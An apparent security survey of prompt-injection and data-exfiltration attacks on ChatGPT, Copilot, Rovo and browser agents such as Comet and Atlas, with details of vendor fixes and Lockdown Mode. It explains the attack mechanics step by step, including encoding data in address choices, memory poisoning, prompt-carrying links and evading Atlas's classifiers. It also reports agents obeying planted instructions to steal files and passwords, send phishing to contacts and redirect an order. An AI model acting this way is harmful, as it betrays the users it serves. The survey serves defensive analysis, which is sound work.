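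Earlier attacks of this kind had relied on ChatGPT adding the stolen data to the end of a web address. OpenAI therefore restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it found them. On 26 September Zvika Babo, a researcher at Radware, reported a workaround that became ZombieAgent. His email contained a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT opened these unchanged, in the order that spelled out the data.

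OpenAI's rule covered what an address contained but let the model choose which addresses to open, so an attacker who can see the requests can learn from that choice. If each of 37 addresses stands for a letter, a digit or a space, each request reveals one character, or about 5.2 bits (log₂ 37). This is slower than putting a whole document in one address, but a password needs only a dozen or so requests. To close this route, the product has to keep the requests from reaching the attacker's server.

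In the zero-click form, the attacker only has to send the email. When the user asks ChatGPT to do anything with Gmail, it reads the inbox and follows the instructions in the attacker's email. The requests leave from OpenAI's servers, whereas in EchoLeak the victim's browser loaded a picture. An employer that monitors its network would therefore see nothing unusual. Pascal Geenens, Radware's director of threat research, had said of ShadowLeak that a company "wouldn't even know information was leaving".

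In the one-click form, the attacker shares a document containing instructions, and the attack runs when the victim gives the document to ChatGPT. Radware's "one-click" label slightly understates the victim's effort, since uploading a file is more deliberate than clicking a link. But people upload documents they have not read because they want a summary, and the instructions can be hidden in tiny or white text.

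Radware also used an uploaded file to make the attack last. OpenAI had expected attackers to target ChatGPT's memory and had set two limits. Once ChatGPT had used a connector in a chat, it could not use memory in that chat, so a malicious email could not add anything to memory. ChatGPT also could not open an attacker's web address stored in memory. But it could still read its memory first and then use a connector, and an uploaded file could still change its memory.

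Babo's file stored two rules in ChatGPT's memory. The first had ChatGPT look up a particular email from the attacker whenever the user wrote anything, and carry out its instructions before answering. The second had it save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The rules contained no web address, so the limit on addresses in memory did not apply. Because the first rule only pointed to an email, an attacker could presumably change the instructions later by sending a new one. Radware also altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice but did not send any data out.

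Attackers can also write to ChatGPT's memory without using a file. *ChatGPT Tainted Memories* (Paz, 2025) described an attack in which a logged-in user clicks a link to a malicious page, which makes the user's browser send ChatGPT a request that writes to its memory. This is an old web weakness called cross-site request forgery, and planting the notes this way requires no prompt injection. The planted notes take effect when the user next asks a question. Paz's firm, LayerX, withheld the technical details, so outsiders cannot easily check how far its claim of full control over a victim's systems holds.

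In Radware's last variant, an email instructs ChatGPT to collect addresses from the inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which then mails the same message to each of them. In its announcement, Radware (2026) warned of a "worm-like attack campaign inside organizations". If each success yields k addresses, and p is the chance that a recipient's ChatGPT acts on the message, each success leads to about k·p more, so the campaign grows only while k·p is above 1. With 100 addresses per success, p has to be above 1%.

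That threshold is harder to reach than it looks. The message comes from the attacker's server, not a colleague's account, and has to get past the spam filter. The recipient must have linked the mailbox to ChatGPT and must ask it about mail while the message is still there. Colleagues also share many contacts, so later rounds reach fewer new people. The warning is most plausible in a company where most staff have linked their work mail.

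OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025, 81 days after Radware reported it, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026. Radware had told the bug-bounty platform in September that an improved version worked every time, but it does not give the number of attempts. It also does not explain what OpenAI changed in December. It describes only the earlier measures, the rule about addresses and the two limits on memory, and Radware got round all of them. The December fix could be a general one, or it could stop only lists of ready-made addresses. There is some reason to expect a narrow fix, since Embrace The Red's 2025 blog post *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* complained that OpenAI had known the root cause of another leak for more than two years.

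### ChatGPhish and the trusted chat window

An attacker can also use ChatGPT's answers to deceive the person reading them. The identity-security firm Permiso first disclosed this attack in *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026.

Permiso's researchers added instructions to the end of a project's description page on GitHub. They opened the page in Firefox and used a menu item that sends a page to ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarised the project correctly, then added a notice saying that someone had connected a new device to the user's account, with a link. The notice had the same formatting as the rest of the answer, and nothing marked the link as coming from the page. The attack also worked on an ordinary web page that the researchers hosted. Permiso stresses that Firefox was not at fault, since it only passed on the text.

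In another version, the answer contained a QR code. When the user scans it with a phone, the computer never handles the address, so the user can't hover over a link to see where it goes, the company's block on known bad sites doesn't apply, and the computer's password manager can't refuse to fill in a password on the wrong domain. In a third version, the chat window loaded a picture automatically, as in EchoLeak, and the attacker learned the reader's IP address, browser type and time of reading.

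ChatGPhish is a milder attack than ZombieAgent. It took nothing from the user's private chats or mail, and the serious harm begins only if the user clicks or scans. Still, the fake warning is much harder to recognize than a suspicious email, because it appears in a window that normally contains only ChatGPT's own words. OpenAI could label each link with the site it came from. It could also show real account warnings only in a part of the screen that the model cannot write to, and tell users so, but users who missed that announcement could still fall for a fake warning.

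Permiso and OpenAI disagreed about whether this was a security flaw. Permiso reported it on 29 April, and OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the problem. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which was marked "not applicable" and later "duplicate", meaning someone else had already reported the issue. Permiso does not mention a fix.

Criminals do exploit trust in the chat window, but by simpler means than prompt injection. The Decoder's *Attackers abuse shared ChatGPT and Claude chats to spread malware* describes attackers who wrote fake error pages inside shared ChatGPT conversations to get people to install an infected program.

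### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (13 February 2026) presented an optional setting for users at higher risk of attack. The setting removes features through which the model could send data out, rather than trying to make the model better at recognising planted instructions. OpenAI calls this "deterministic" because the restriction holds whatever the model produces. OpenAI's help article *Lockdown Mode* lists the effects.

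| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only; results may be missing or out of date |
| Pictures | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Users cannot give it network access |
| Files | ChatGPT cannot download them for analysis; uploads still work |
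| Apps on personal and small-business accounts | No live access or write actions where these conflict with the protections |
| Memory, uploads, sharing of conversations, network access in the coding tool Codex | Unchanged |

Lockdown Mode's most important restriction is that ChatGPT browses stored copies of web pages. When it opens an address, no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server has nothing to record. That should defeat ZombieAgent's spelling trick however the model behaves, because the trick depends on the attacker seeing which addresses ChatGPT opens.

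OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode to organisations on its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, where an administrator assigns it to chosen members. On 4 June 2026 it began extending the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. These users turn it on themselves in the security settings. In February OpenAI said it had designed the mode for a small group with unusually high security needs, such as company leaders and the security staff of well-known organisations, and that most people did not need it.

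Lockdown Mode removes much of what ChatGPT can do, including current web results, both features that carry out long tasks, the shopping agent and the personal finance tool. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) adds that personal accounts could still use connectors whose data OpenAI had already copied to its own servers, because searching that copy sends no live request. Someone in this mode might still find last month's email but could not have ChatGPT send a reply. Turning on either Lockdown Mode or Developer Mode turns off the other.

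In larger organisations, administrators choose which apps stay available in Lockdown Mode, because some work depends on them. OpenAI advises administrators not to allow write actions whose results outsiders might see. For example, if ChatGPT can comment on a public project page, an attacker could use those comments to exfiltrate data, even though they go through an approved app.

According to the help article, Lockdown Mode does not guarantee safety, does not affect memory, and can be turned off for a single chat. If a user turned it off to look up today's news, for example, a malicious note saved earlier would still be in memory, and the routes for sending data out would be open again.

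Willison (2026) inferred from the launch of Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's ordinary settings must lack "robust protection" against an attacker determined to extract data. He also quoted OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who said the mode was not meant for everyone and that the loss of function was worthwhile for people at higher risk. The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI has judged that most users are better off with the features and the risk. This raises the general question of whether product makers should make that choice for users through default settings.

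### The pop-up that escaped Lockdown Mode

Check Point Research, the research arm of the security firm Check Point, had found an unguarded way to get data out of ChatGPT before it reported on Lockdown Mode. Its *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), published on 30 March, described a hidden path to the internet from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. In early November the firm disclosed a second way to get data out, through the part of the product that displays web pages.

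When ChatGPT writes a web page, it can show a working preview inside the conversation. The page may contain harmful code, so OpenAI runs it in a sandbox made of iframes, which are pages embedded in other pages. The sandbox keeps the code away from ChatGPT's cookies and stored data, and the user must approve any contact with outside servers.

A website's settings control what a sandboxed frame may do. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), OpenAI's settings allowed the preview to open pop-up windows outside the sandbox. OpenAI had tried to prevent misuse by altering the function that opens windows, so a direct attempt from the previewed page failed. But the browser gives each new frame its own copy of that function. Alexey Bukhteyev, the Check Point researcher who found the flaw, put a second frame inside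 the page and used its unaltered copy to open a window. Lockdown Mode's restrictions did not apply to that window because it was outside the sandbox.

OpenAI had put its block inside the page where the attacker's code was running, and that code could get round it. Copilot's code sandbox failed for much the same reason. OpenAI repaired the flaw by having the browser enforce the limit. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that on 18 September 2026 the company removed the two sandbox permissions that had caused the problem. Check Point tested again and found that its method no longer worked. Removing the permissions is a better repair than blocking nested frames would have been, because OpenAI does not have to anticipate every way of reaching the function.

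The victim had to be talking to a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share, made by the attacker. In the demonstration, the malicious GPT sent the user's messages to the attacker's server during the conversation. On the older desktop program, ChatGPT Classic, this needed no click because the program let a page open a window without user action. The researchers also used the window to show a fake ChatGPT update, though the user still had to click to download it. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* mentions a malicious prompt or a shared chat as other possible starting points.

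TechRadar's headline describes access to the entire chat history. InfoCom's *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026) describes the narrower theft of messages while the user talked to the malicious GPT, and notes that the research documents no mass theft of real conversations.

Attackers have already persuaded people to open a malicious GPT. TechRadar's *Hackers host fake ChatGPT model on its official website* describes a campaign in which criminals gave a custom GPT a name that resembled an official model. Its address began with chatgpt.com, and it sent visitors to a page that tricked them into installing malware. The security firm Huntress responded to at least 40 incidents. The campaign did not use the flaw Check Point reported. People who turn on Lockdown Mode are probably warier than average, though they may also trust the product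 more once it is on.

### A shared conversation that ran code

In October 2026 a different flaw in the same preview feature let an attacker take over a ChatGPT session. The security firm Parameter Labs disclosed it in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*. According to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026), Parameter Labs reported the flaw on 18 October, OpenAI raised its priority on 21 October and blocked the attack on the web version on 26 October, and the firm published on 28 October.

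The attacker prepared a conversation with two elements, a page preview and an interactive graph, and shared it through ChatGPT's normal link feature. ChatGPT used an outside software library called MathLive for its graphs, and MathLive includes an on-screen keyboard for typing formulas. Willison explains how the attack got from the preview to the main page:

1. The keyboard's code, which ran in the main ChatGPT page, accepted messages from any frame without checking the sender. The sandboxed preview could therefore send it a message.
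2. The keyboard inserted the content of that message into the main page. The attacker used this to add a new frame with no sandbox.
3. ChatGPT's Content Security Policy still blocked scripts written directly into the page and allowed them only from a few domains. One of these was YouTube, which had a service that could return the attacker's own code in a form the browser would run.

The code then ran as part of chatgpt.com, with the victim's login. It could list the victim's conversations, open ones the victim had never shared, send their content out and take actions in the account. In the first version, the victim had to click on the preview. A later version opened the preview automatically, so the victim only had to follow the link.

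The third step resembles EchoLeak, in which a permitted Microsoft service forwarded a request to an outsider, except that here the permitted service returned the attacker's code to the browser. Otherwise this was an ordinary web attack that did not require the model to follow a planted instruction. Lockdown Mode probably would not have helped, since it mainly limits ChatGPT's own features, and the attacker's code used the victim's session directly. Conversation sharing also stays on in that mode.

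The fault lay in ordinary code, so engineers could find and repair it quickly. OpenAI took eight days, compared with 81 for ZombieAgent. MathLive also changed its default on 31 October, so its keyboard now accepts messages only from its own site unless a developer allows others. That protects other products that use the library, including any whose developers never heard of this attack. Parameter Labs tested only on accounts it controlled and found no sign of real abuse. OpenAI paid it $5,000, which Willison thought "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw.

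### What people link and what they switch on

The number of people these attacks could have reached depends largely on how many have linked an account, which OpenAI does not appear to have published. Radware gives only the total of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. If 1% of them had linked a mailbox, which is a guess, that would be 8 million mailboxes. There also seem to be no public figures on which services people link most or how long they leave them linked.

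OpenAI also does not state in its announcement or help article how many people have turned on Lockdown Mode. The share is probably small, because the setting is off by default, it removes popular features, and OpenAI tells most users they do not need it.

TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes another flaw that Check Point found, which it disclosed in September 2026. ChatGPT runs each user's code in a separate container, a kind of sandbox, and containers belonging to different accounts cannot contact each other. But they could all reach the same internal server for software packages and leave notes there that the others could read. The attacker first needed the victim's session to check that server, for example through a shared conversation or a custom GPT. The attacker could then leave instructions on the server and collect the results from it. OpenAI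 has since retired the server.

In the demonstration, ChatGPT read the victim's Gmail and passed the contents to the attacker's session while answering an ordinary question. ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko* reports that the only visible sign was a small "Talked to Gmail" note beside the answer. A user who had linked Gmail months earlier for a single task would have been just as exposed as one who used the connection every day. Without the link, the attacker could still have reached what the user typed in the conversation, but not the mailbox.

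## Links that carry a ready-written prompt

A web address can end in parameters, small pieces of data for the site to use, such as the words someone typed into a search engine. Makers of AI assistants adopted this convention for prompts, so a link can open the assistant with a question already filled in. Microsoft (2026) lists Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok among the products that accept such links.

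Links that carry a prompt save typing. A browser shortcut can pass a search straight to the assistant, and a website's "Summarize with AI" button can open the reader's own assistant with a request to summarise the article. Some products put the prompt in the input box and wait for the user to press Enter, while others run it as soon as the page loads. Varonis' *Reprompt* (January 2026) describes how the consumer version of Copilot ran a prompt from the link's address as if the user had typed and sent it.

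### A stranger's words in the user's place

In EchoLeak and ZombieAgent, the attacker's text arrived in an email, so the product could label it as outside content, though such labels only weakly constrain a model. With a prompt link, the product labels the attacker's text as the user's message, so even a model that respected role labels perfectly would follow it.

Web engineers dealt with a similar problem long before AI assistants. Cross-site request forgery, which Microsoft calls a "One-Click attack", makes a person's browser send an unwanted request to a site where that person is logged in. OWASP's *Cross Site Request Forgery (CSRF)*, a guide from a web-security foundation, gives the example of Alice, who is logged in to her bank. Maria sends her a link that appears to lead to pictures, but its address contains a request to transfer money to Maria's account. When Alice clicks, her browser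 automatically attaches the cookie that proves she is logged in, so the bank cannot tell the request from one she meant to make.

Forgery normally lets an attacker change things but not read them. OWASP explains that the site's reply goes to the victim, so forcing Alice's browser to open her bank statement only shows Alice her own statement. An assistant removes this limit because one prompt can ask it both to find the data and to send it somewhere. A request that only reads data, which was fairly harmless on an ordinary website, can therefore be used to steal it.

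The usual defence against forgery is also poorly suited to prompt links. A site puts a secret random value into its own forms and rejects requests that lack it. This works for a bank, which doesn't want other websites to start transfers, but makers of assistants want other people to write prompt links, and those people cannot know the secret value.

Newer browsers also help by adding headers to each request that describe its context, including how the site it came from relates to the site receiving it, according to MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*. web.dev's *Protect your resources from web attacks with Fetch Metadata* describes a policy that uses these headers to block requests from other sites but allows direct navigations, including ordinary clicks on links. That exception is sensible when opening a page only displays something, but it lets the attack through when opening the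 page also starts an assistant with access to someone's mail.

### SearchLeak

SearchLeak, an attack that Varonis published in June 2026, affected the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which searches an employee's mail, meetings and files. The victim only had to click a link to Microsoft's own site. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) divides the attack into three stages.

1. The search page accepted a query in its address. Microsoft intended this for plain searches, but Copilot also followed instructions placed there. The researchers' link told it to find an email, take the title and write that title into the address of a picture.
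2. Microsoft had planned for answers that contain HTML, the code that web pages consist of. It wrapped each finished answer in a block that the browser treats as plain text. But Copilot displays an answer while it is still producing it, and until the wrapper arrived the browser treated the code as code. It requested the picture at once. Engineers call this a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two processes gets there first.
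3. The page's Content Security Policy should have blocked a picture from an unknown server. It allowed Bing, however, and Bing's image search fetches any picture whose address it receives, so Bing passed the title on to the attacker's server.

Good engineering should have prevented the second stage. A check on the finished answer comes too late if the browser acts on the answer before it is complete. Taler recommends cleaning the output at the moment of display, which for a streamed answer means cleaning every piece before the browser receives it.

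Taler says the attack needed all three stages. Without the race, the browser would have treated the picture code as text, and without Bing, it would have refused the request. Fixing any one stage would have stopped this attack but left the others available for new ones. Cato's researchers did get data out through Bing again later that summer. In its 4 June advisory, Microsoft said it had already fixed the flaw on its own servers and knew of no exploitation, but did not explain the fix.

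The published demonstration stole the subject line of a single email, which matters because many services put login codes there. Taler also lists salary data, acquisition plans and meeting notes as possible losses, but the demonstration does not show theft on that scale.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical but scored its severity at 6.5 out of 10. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 because it judged that the attack needed no user interaction. Microsoft's score fits the published attack better, since nothing happens until someone opens the link. Still, needing a click on a genuine Microsoft link is a much smaller obstacle for attackers than the lower score suggests.

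### CoSnitch

CoSnitch, like Reprompt, affected the consumer Copilot. By the time of this research, a prompt in the link's address by itself only filled the input box, and the user still had to press Enter. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that a second, undocumented parameter removed that step, so the prompt ran when the page loaded.

The researchers learned of the parameter from Copilot. They asked how a prompt could run without user action, and Copilot answered that it could not. When they kept asking why, Copilot mentioned the parameter and described the protections that supposedly disabled it. Models are often wrong about their own products, so this answer alone was weak evidence, but the researchers built the link and it worked. Apparently Microsoft had tried to disable the function and missed a case.

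Users can connect Gmail, Google Drive, a calendar and OneDrive to the consumer Copilot. Once running, the prompt could make Copilot search all of these. In one test Copilot retrieved an email containing a password in plain text. Copilot could then put the data into a web address and open it, because it can fetch web pages to summarise them. The attack continued even if the victim closed the tab straight after it loaded.

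An attacker could steal what Copilot's memory held about the user by using the prompt to request all of it. An attacker could also leave instructions in memory for later chats. Varonis demonstrated a separate way to plant such instructions, without the special link. Hidden text on a web page contained an instruction to save a note, and Copilot followed it when the user asked for a summary of the page. The summary looked normal. In one example, the planted note made Copilot describe a known software flaw as harmless. Changing a password does not remove such a note, because it is not part of the login.

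| | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Consumer Copilot |
| What ran the prompt | The search page's normal parameter | An undocumented second parameter |
| Data within reach | Everything the employee could search at work | Connected accounts, chat history and memory |
| How the data left | The browser loaded a picture through Bing | Copilot opened a web address |
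| Effect on later chats | None shown | Notes planted in memory |
| Microsoft's score | 6.5 | 8.8 |

The fourth row matters most for repairs. After the prompt had run, SearchLeak depended on two ordinary web flaws that engineers know how to fix. In CoSnitch the data left through a feature that was working as intended, so it was more important to stop the prompt from running. CoSnitch scored higher because Microsoft rated the possible damage to the integrity and availability of data as high, whereas for SearchLeak it had counted only loss of confidentiality. Notes planted in memory would justify the integrity rating, but the availability rating is harder to explain from what Varonis published.

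Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the fix on 18 August 2026. The fix took about eight months, twice as long as EchoLeak's, and neither company has explained the delay. Reprompt became public in the meantime, so for about seven months anyone could read that Copilot had run prompts from its web address and look for another way to make it do so. Microsoft credits three people, including one of its own employees, with reporting CoSnitch, which suggests that the parameter was not very hard to find. Varonis saw no evidence of abuse, and Microsoft's record lists the flaw as not exploited. But a theft would have looked like Copilot opening a web page, so a victim's employer would have had little chance of noticing it.

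Atlassian, which makes project management software, took equally long to fix a similar flaw in its assistant Rovo. According to loacker's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, Atlassian was first notified on 4 November 2025 and fixed the flaw on 8 July 2026. The company took two months to assess the report. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) adds that an attacker could send the same link to everybody, because Atlassian's site filled in each victim's organisation.

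### "Summarize with AI" buttons

The attacks so far in this section were demonstrations by researchers, but companies have used the same feature on real readers for marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some "Summarize with AI" buttons ask the assistant for a summary and also tell it to store the company in memory as a source to trust or recommend. The reader gets the summary and has no reason to suspect the instruction about memory.

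Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were genuine businesses, and one was a security vendor. The more aggressive prompts tried to put whole passages of advertising into the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a code package that its makers advertised as a way to get a website into an assistant's memory.

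These are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the note, only that the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported earlier. The number of affected memories could therefore be quite small. The number of companies is probably higher than 31, because the sample comes from email and misses buttons that appear only on web pages.

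Even a short note could still do a lot of harm if it succeeds. Microsoft imagines a finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog and weeks later asks the same assistant to compare suppliers. The assistant favours the blog's owner, and nothing in the answer reveals the click's influence. Microsoft also warns that many of these sites have comment sections. If an assistant has stored a site as authoritative, it may give more weight to strangers' comments there.

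### Why checking the link does not help

Security training has long told people to check where a link leads and to trust it if the domain is real. The links in these attacks lead to real domains, so an employee who checks the address, sees Microsoft's name and clicks has followed the training. Taler points out that phishing filters let the SearchLeak link through because its domain is real.

The newer advice is to read the rest of the address too. Microsoft suggests hovering over links, especially those that point to an AI assistant, and treating them with as much caution as a program download. Taler suggests looking for long, encoded parameters. Both suggestions make sense for a security team but are hard for everyone else to follow. Browsers encode spaces and punctuation as strings of symbols, which makes a prompt in an address hard to read, and many harmless links are just as long. Phone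 users have no pointer to hover with. The feature would also be useless to people who treated every assistant link as a possible virus.

Varonis also advises users to read a pre-filled prompt before they run it. That is good advice when the product waits for the user to submit the prompt, but with Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, the prompt ran before anyone could see it.

Reading the whole link may not reveal what an attacker will ask for. In Reprompt, the link contained only the first instruction. Copilot then fetched further instructions from the researchers' server, each based on its previous reply. Microsoft gives companies search queries for finding assistant links that contain words related to memory and trust. These should catch marketers who use the standard tools, but an attacker can choose other words.

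Microsoft's advice to check the assistant's saved memories periodically is more useful, because it works however the note got there. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to justify a suspicious recommendation. That may expose a planted note, but the note is still in the context when the model writes its justification, so a convincing answer doesn't rule one out.

### Wait, ask or ignore

Users cannot do much about these links, so protection depends on the product's design. The smallest change is to fill in the prompt but not run it until the user presses Enter. This keeps most of the convenience and stops an attack on people who only meant to open a page. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 employees click a malicious link. A product that runs prompts immediately would run this one 50 times. If it waited for Enter and one person in five pressed it, the prompt would run 10 times. Waiting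 helps less with "Summarize with AI" buttons, because nearly everyone who clicks one wants the summary and will press Enter. In a long prompt, the part about memory may also be hidden below the visible edge of the input box.

Another option is for the product to ask users to confirm before it runs the prompt, showing them the full text and telling them it came from a link. Users would then know that somebody else wrote it. Varonis found that Rovo showed no warning, asked for no confirmation and did not mark the conversation as having started from outside. Asking every time risks approval fatigue, so a product would do better to ask only when the prompt needs private data or tries to change memory.

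The strictest fix is to ignore the parameter altogether. This protects even inattentive users, and no wording gets around it, but it also breaks every shortcut and legitimate button that uses the parameter. CoSnitch shows that engineers can get this wrong too, since a function that Microsoft had apparently disabled still worked through one parameter. A server that discards all unexpected parameters would be safer than one that blocks a list of known bad ones. After Atlassian's repair, loacker confirmed that crafted links no longer insert and run instructions in Rovo, though the report leaves unclear whether Rovo still accepts a prompt that the user sends by hand.

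Makers could also combine these options by using the browser headers that MDN describes. A product could run a prompt immediately when the request comes from one of its own pages, and fill it in and wait for the user to press Enter when the request comes from anywhere else. web.dev notes that some browsers do not send the headers, and the product should wait for Enter in those browsers too.

That does not protect a reader who presses Enter because she wants the summary. David C's rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text suggests that a conversation started from an outside link could run without connected accounts, memory or the ability to open further addresses. The restriction would have to last for the whole conversation, because the link's text stays in the context after the user's next message. Summarizing a public article requires none of those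 things, so legitimate summary buttons would keep working. The rule would suit the consumer Copilot well, but not the search page in SearchLeak, which exists to search private data. There, the safer choice is to fill in the query and let the employee send it.

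## Browser agents that act inside the user's logged-in accounts

A browser agent is an AI system that reads pages, clicks and types in a web browser on the user's behalf. It needs no connectors because it works in the user's own browser session, and most people's browsers are already logged in to their mail, shops and social networks. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, built a browser called Comet around such an agent, and OpenAI launched one called Atlas in October 2025. Google and Microsoft added assistants to Chrome and Edge. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension that users add to a browser they already have.

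### What the same-origin policy does

The same-origin policy, a browser rule from the mid-1990s, lets a user safely keep a bank, a mailbox and a stranger's web page open side by side. An origin is the protocol, domain and port in a page's address, or roughly one website. Code from one origin may not read or change a page from another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes a user who has a malicious site and her bank open in two tabs. The malicious site's code cannot read the bank's page or the cookie that proves she is logged in, even if the malicious page embeds the bank's page in a frame.

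The browser's same-origin policy restricts what one site's code can read from another site, but it doesn't restrict the user. She can read her bank balance in one tab and type it into another, and the browser treats this as intentional. An agent working in her browser can do the same. Suppose she asks it to summarise a page that contains hidden or visible instructions to look up her balance and enter it in a form. The agent opens the bank's site, where she is logged in, reads the balance, then returns and types it into the form. The malicious site's code never accesses the bank's page, so the policy doesn't block the theft.

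Browser agents that act inside a user's logged-in accounts revive cross-site request forgery, according to Zenity Labs' report *Grand Theft Atlas*. Roesner and Kohlbrenner draw a similar conclusion. If an agent can work across sites, the same-origin policy protects the user only as well as the agent resists planted instructions.

They tested seven products by hand in late January and early February 2026, including Atlas with and without Agent Mode, the setting that lets it act on pages.

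| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads passwords shown as dots | Types into pages when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, when logged in | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Atlas without Agent Mode | No | No | Only after a switch to Agent Mode |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
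| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The products in the last three rows gave up usefulness for safety. Firefox's assistant, for example, received only the text of the outer page, and only when the user pressed a button to summarise it.

In Atlas's Agent Mode, Roesner and Kohlbrenner got a page to steal the content of a frame from another site, and got a frame to steal content from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying because many ordinary pages carry advertisements in frames, while sites with secrets usually block other pages from displaying them in frames. Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet had the same access, but their models refused the researchers' simple planted instructions.

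In the paper's basic test of whether an agent obeys a page, the user asked the agent to do what the page said, which makes the attacker's job much easier. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete injection attack. The paper did lack one, but Zenity had already sent OpenAI two attacks that included a complete injection.

### A calendar invite that opened local files

On 3 March, Zenity (2026) announced a family of attacks called PleaseFix. The name refers to ClickFix, a trick in which attackers persuade people to carry out the harmful steps themselves. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes the attack on Comet.

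The researchers sent a calendar invite with an ordinary title, names and an agenda. They planted text below the agenda, after a long run of blank lines, so a person would have had to scroll to see it, but Comet read the whole invite. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the planted text sent it to the researchers' website, which presented the next steps as part of accepting. Comet browsed the folders on the user's computer, opened a file containing passwords, put the contents into a web address and loaded that address. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser*, a shorter companion post, reports that the attack took less than a minute.

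Zenity calls the technique intent collision. The agent merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan, so it treats opening a file as a step towards accepting the meeting. Any browser can show local files at file:// addresses, but normally only when the user goes to one. In Comet, the model decided when that was necessary. In one version of the attack, Comet detected a problem but warned the user only after the data had been sent. In another version, which ran in the background, the user saw no warning.

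Zenity reported the flaw on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity rated it critical. TechRepublic's *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files* reports that the researchers got around the first patch, in January, by writing the file path differently. The second patch changed the browser's code to block the agent from file:// addresses, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February that it worked. Because the block is in the code, the model cannot open local files, however persuasive the planted text is. Users lose little, since few people need a browser agent to look through their disk.

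The block covers only one kind of target. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* describes a second attack on Comet, in which the agent used 1Password, with the user's authorisation, and could steal single passwords or take over the account. The attack did not rely on a flaw in 1Password's own software. The makers of Comet and 1Password both shipped fixes, but The Decoder reports that some were optional, which left the default configuration exposed.

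### Atlas, WhatsApp and an Amazon order

Zenity then turned to OpenAI's Atlas because it thought Atlas was the best protected. Atlas could not open local files or reach programs running on the user's machine. The researchers presented their results in August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

Researchers planted a comment under a post on X that mentioned a newsletter. When a user asked Atlas to sign up for the newsletter, the comment led Atlas to the researchers' site. The site presented the signup as requiring a few tasks first, in a supposed mock version of WhatsApp. Atlas had four checks that might have stopped the attack.

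| Atlas's check | Weakness that Zenity found |
|---|---|
| Classifier looking for malicious pages | It judged one screenful at a time, so instructions spread down a long page looked harmless |
| Classifier looking for planted instructions | It reacted strongly to English and barely to Hebrew |
| Check on sensitive sites | It ran when Atlas navigated to WhatsApp, and only judged whether the user seemed to want that |
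| Standing instruction to confirm before sending a message | The planted text gave the confirmation in advance, in the user's voice |

The researchers found the first weakness by accident: Atlas carried on more often on a small laptop screen than on a large desktop one, because each view contained less of the page. All four checks depended on a model's judgement of appearance, which an attacker controls. Atlas ended up in the real WhatsApp Web and sent a phishing message to every contact, while its red ribbon marked the site as sensitive throughout.

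Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* adds that the message asked recipients to sign up for the newsletter too, so the attack could spread from user to user, as Radware warned ZombieAgent might. Recipients are more likely to act on the message because it comes from a friend's account. But few of them probably use a browser agent. Gulf News describes adoption as modest, partly because the agents are slow.

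In the other demonstration, Atlas opened Amazon, filled the cart and changed the delivery address to the researchers' own. Over a couple of days of attempts, it stopped at the final purchase button every time. Zenity concluded that the limit was in Atlas's code, so the researchers had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus, which had received no planted instructions, placed it because it mistook Atlas for the customer. It then described the order as an Xbox, though the cart held a tablet.

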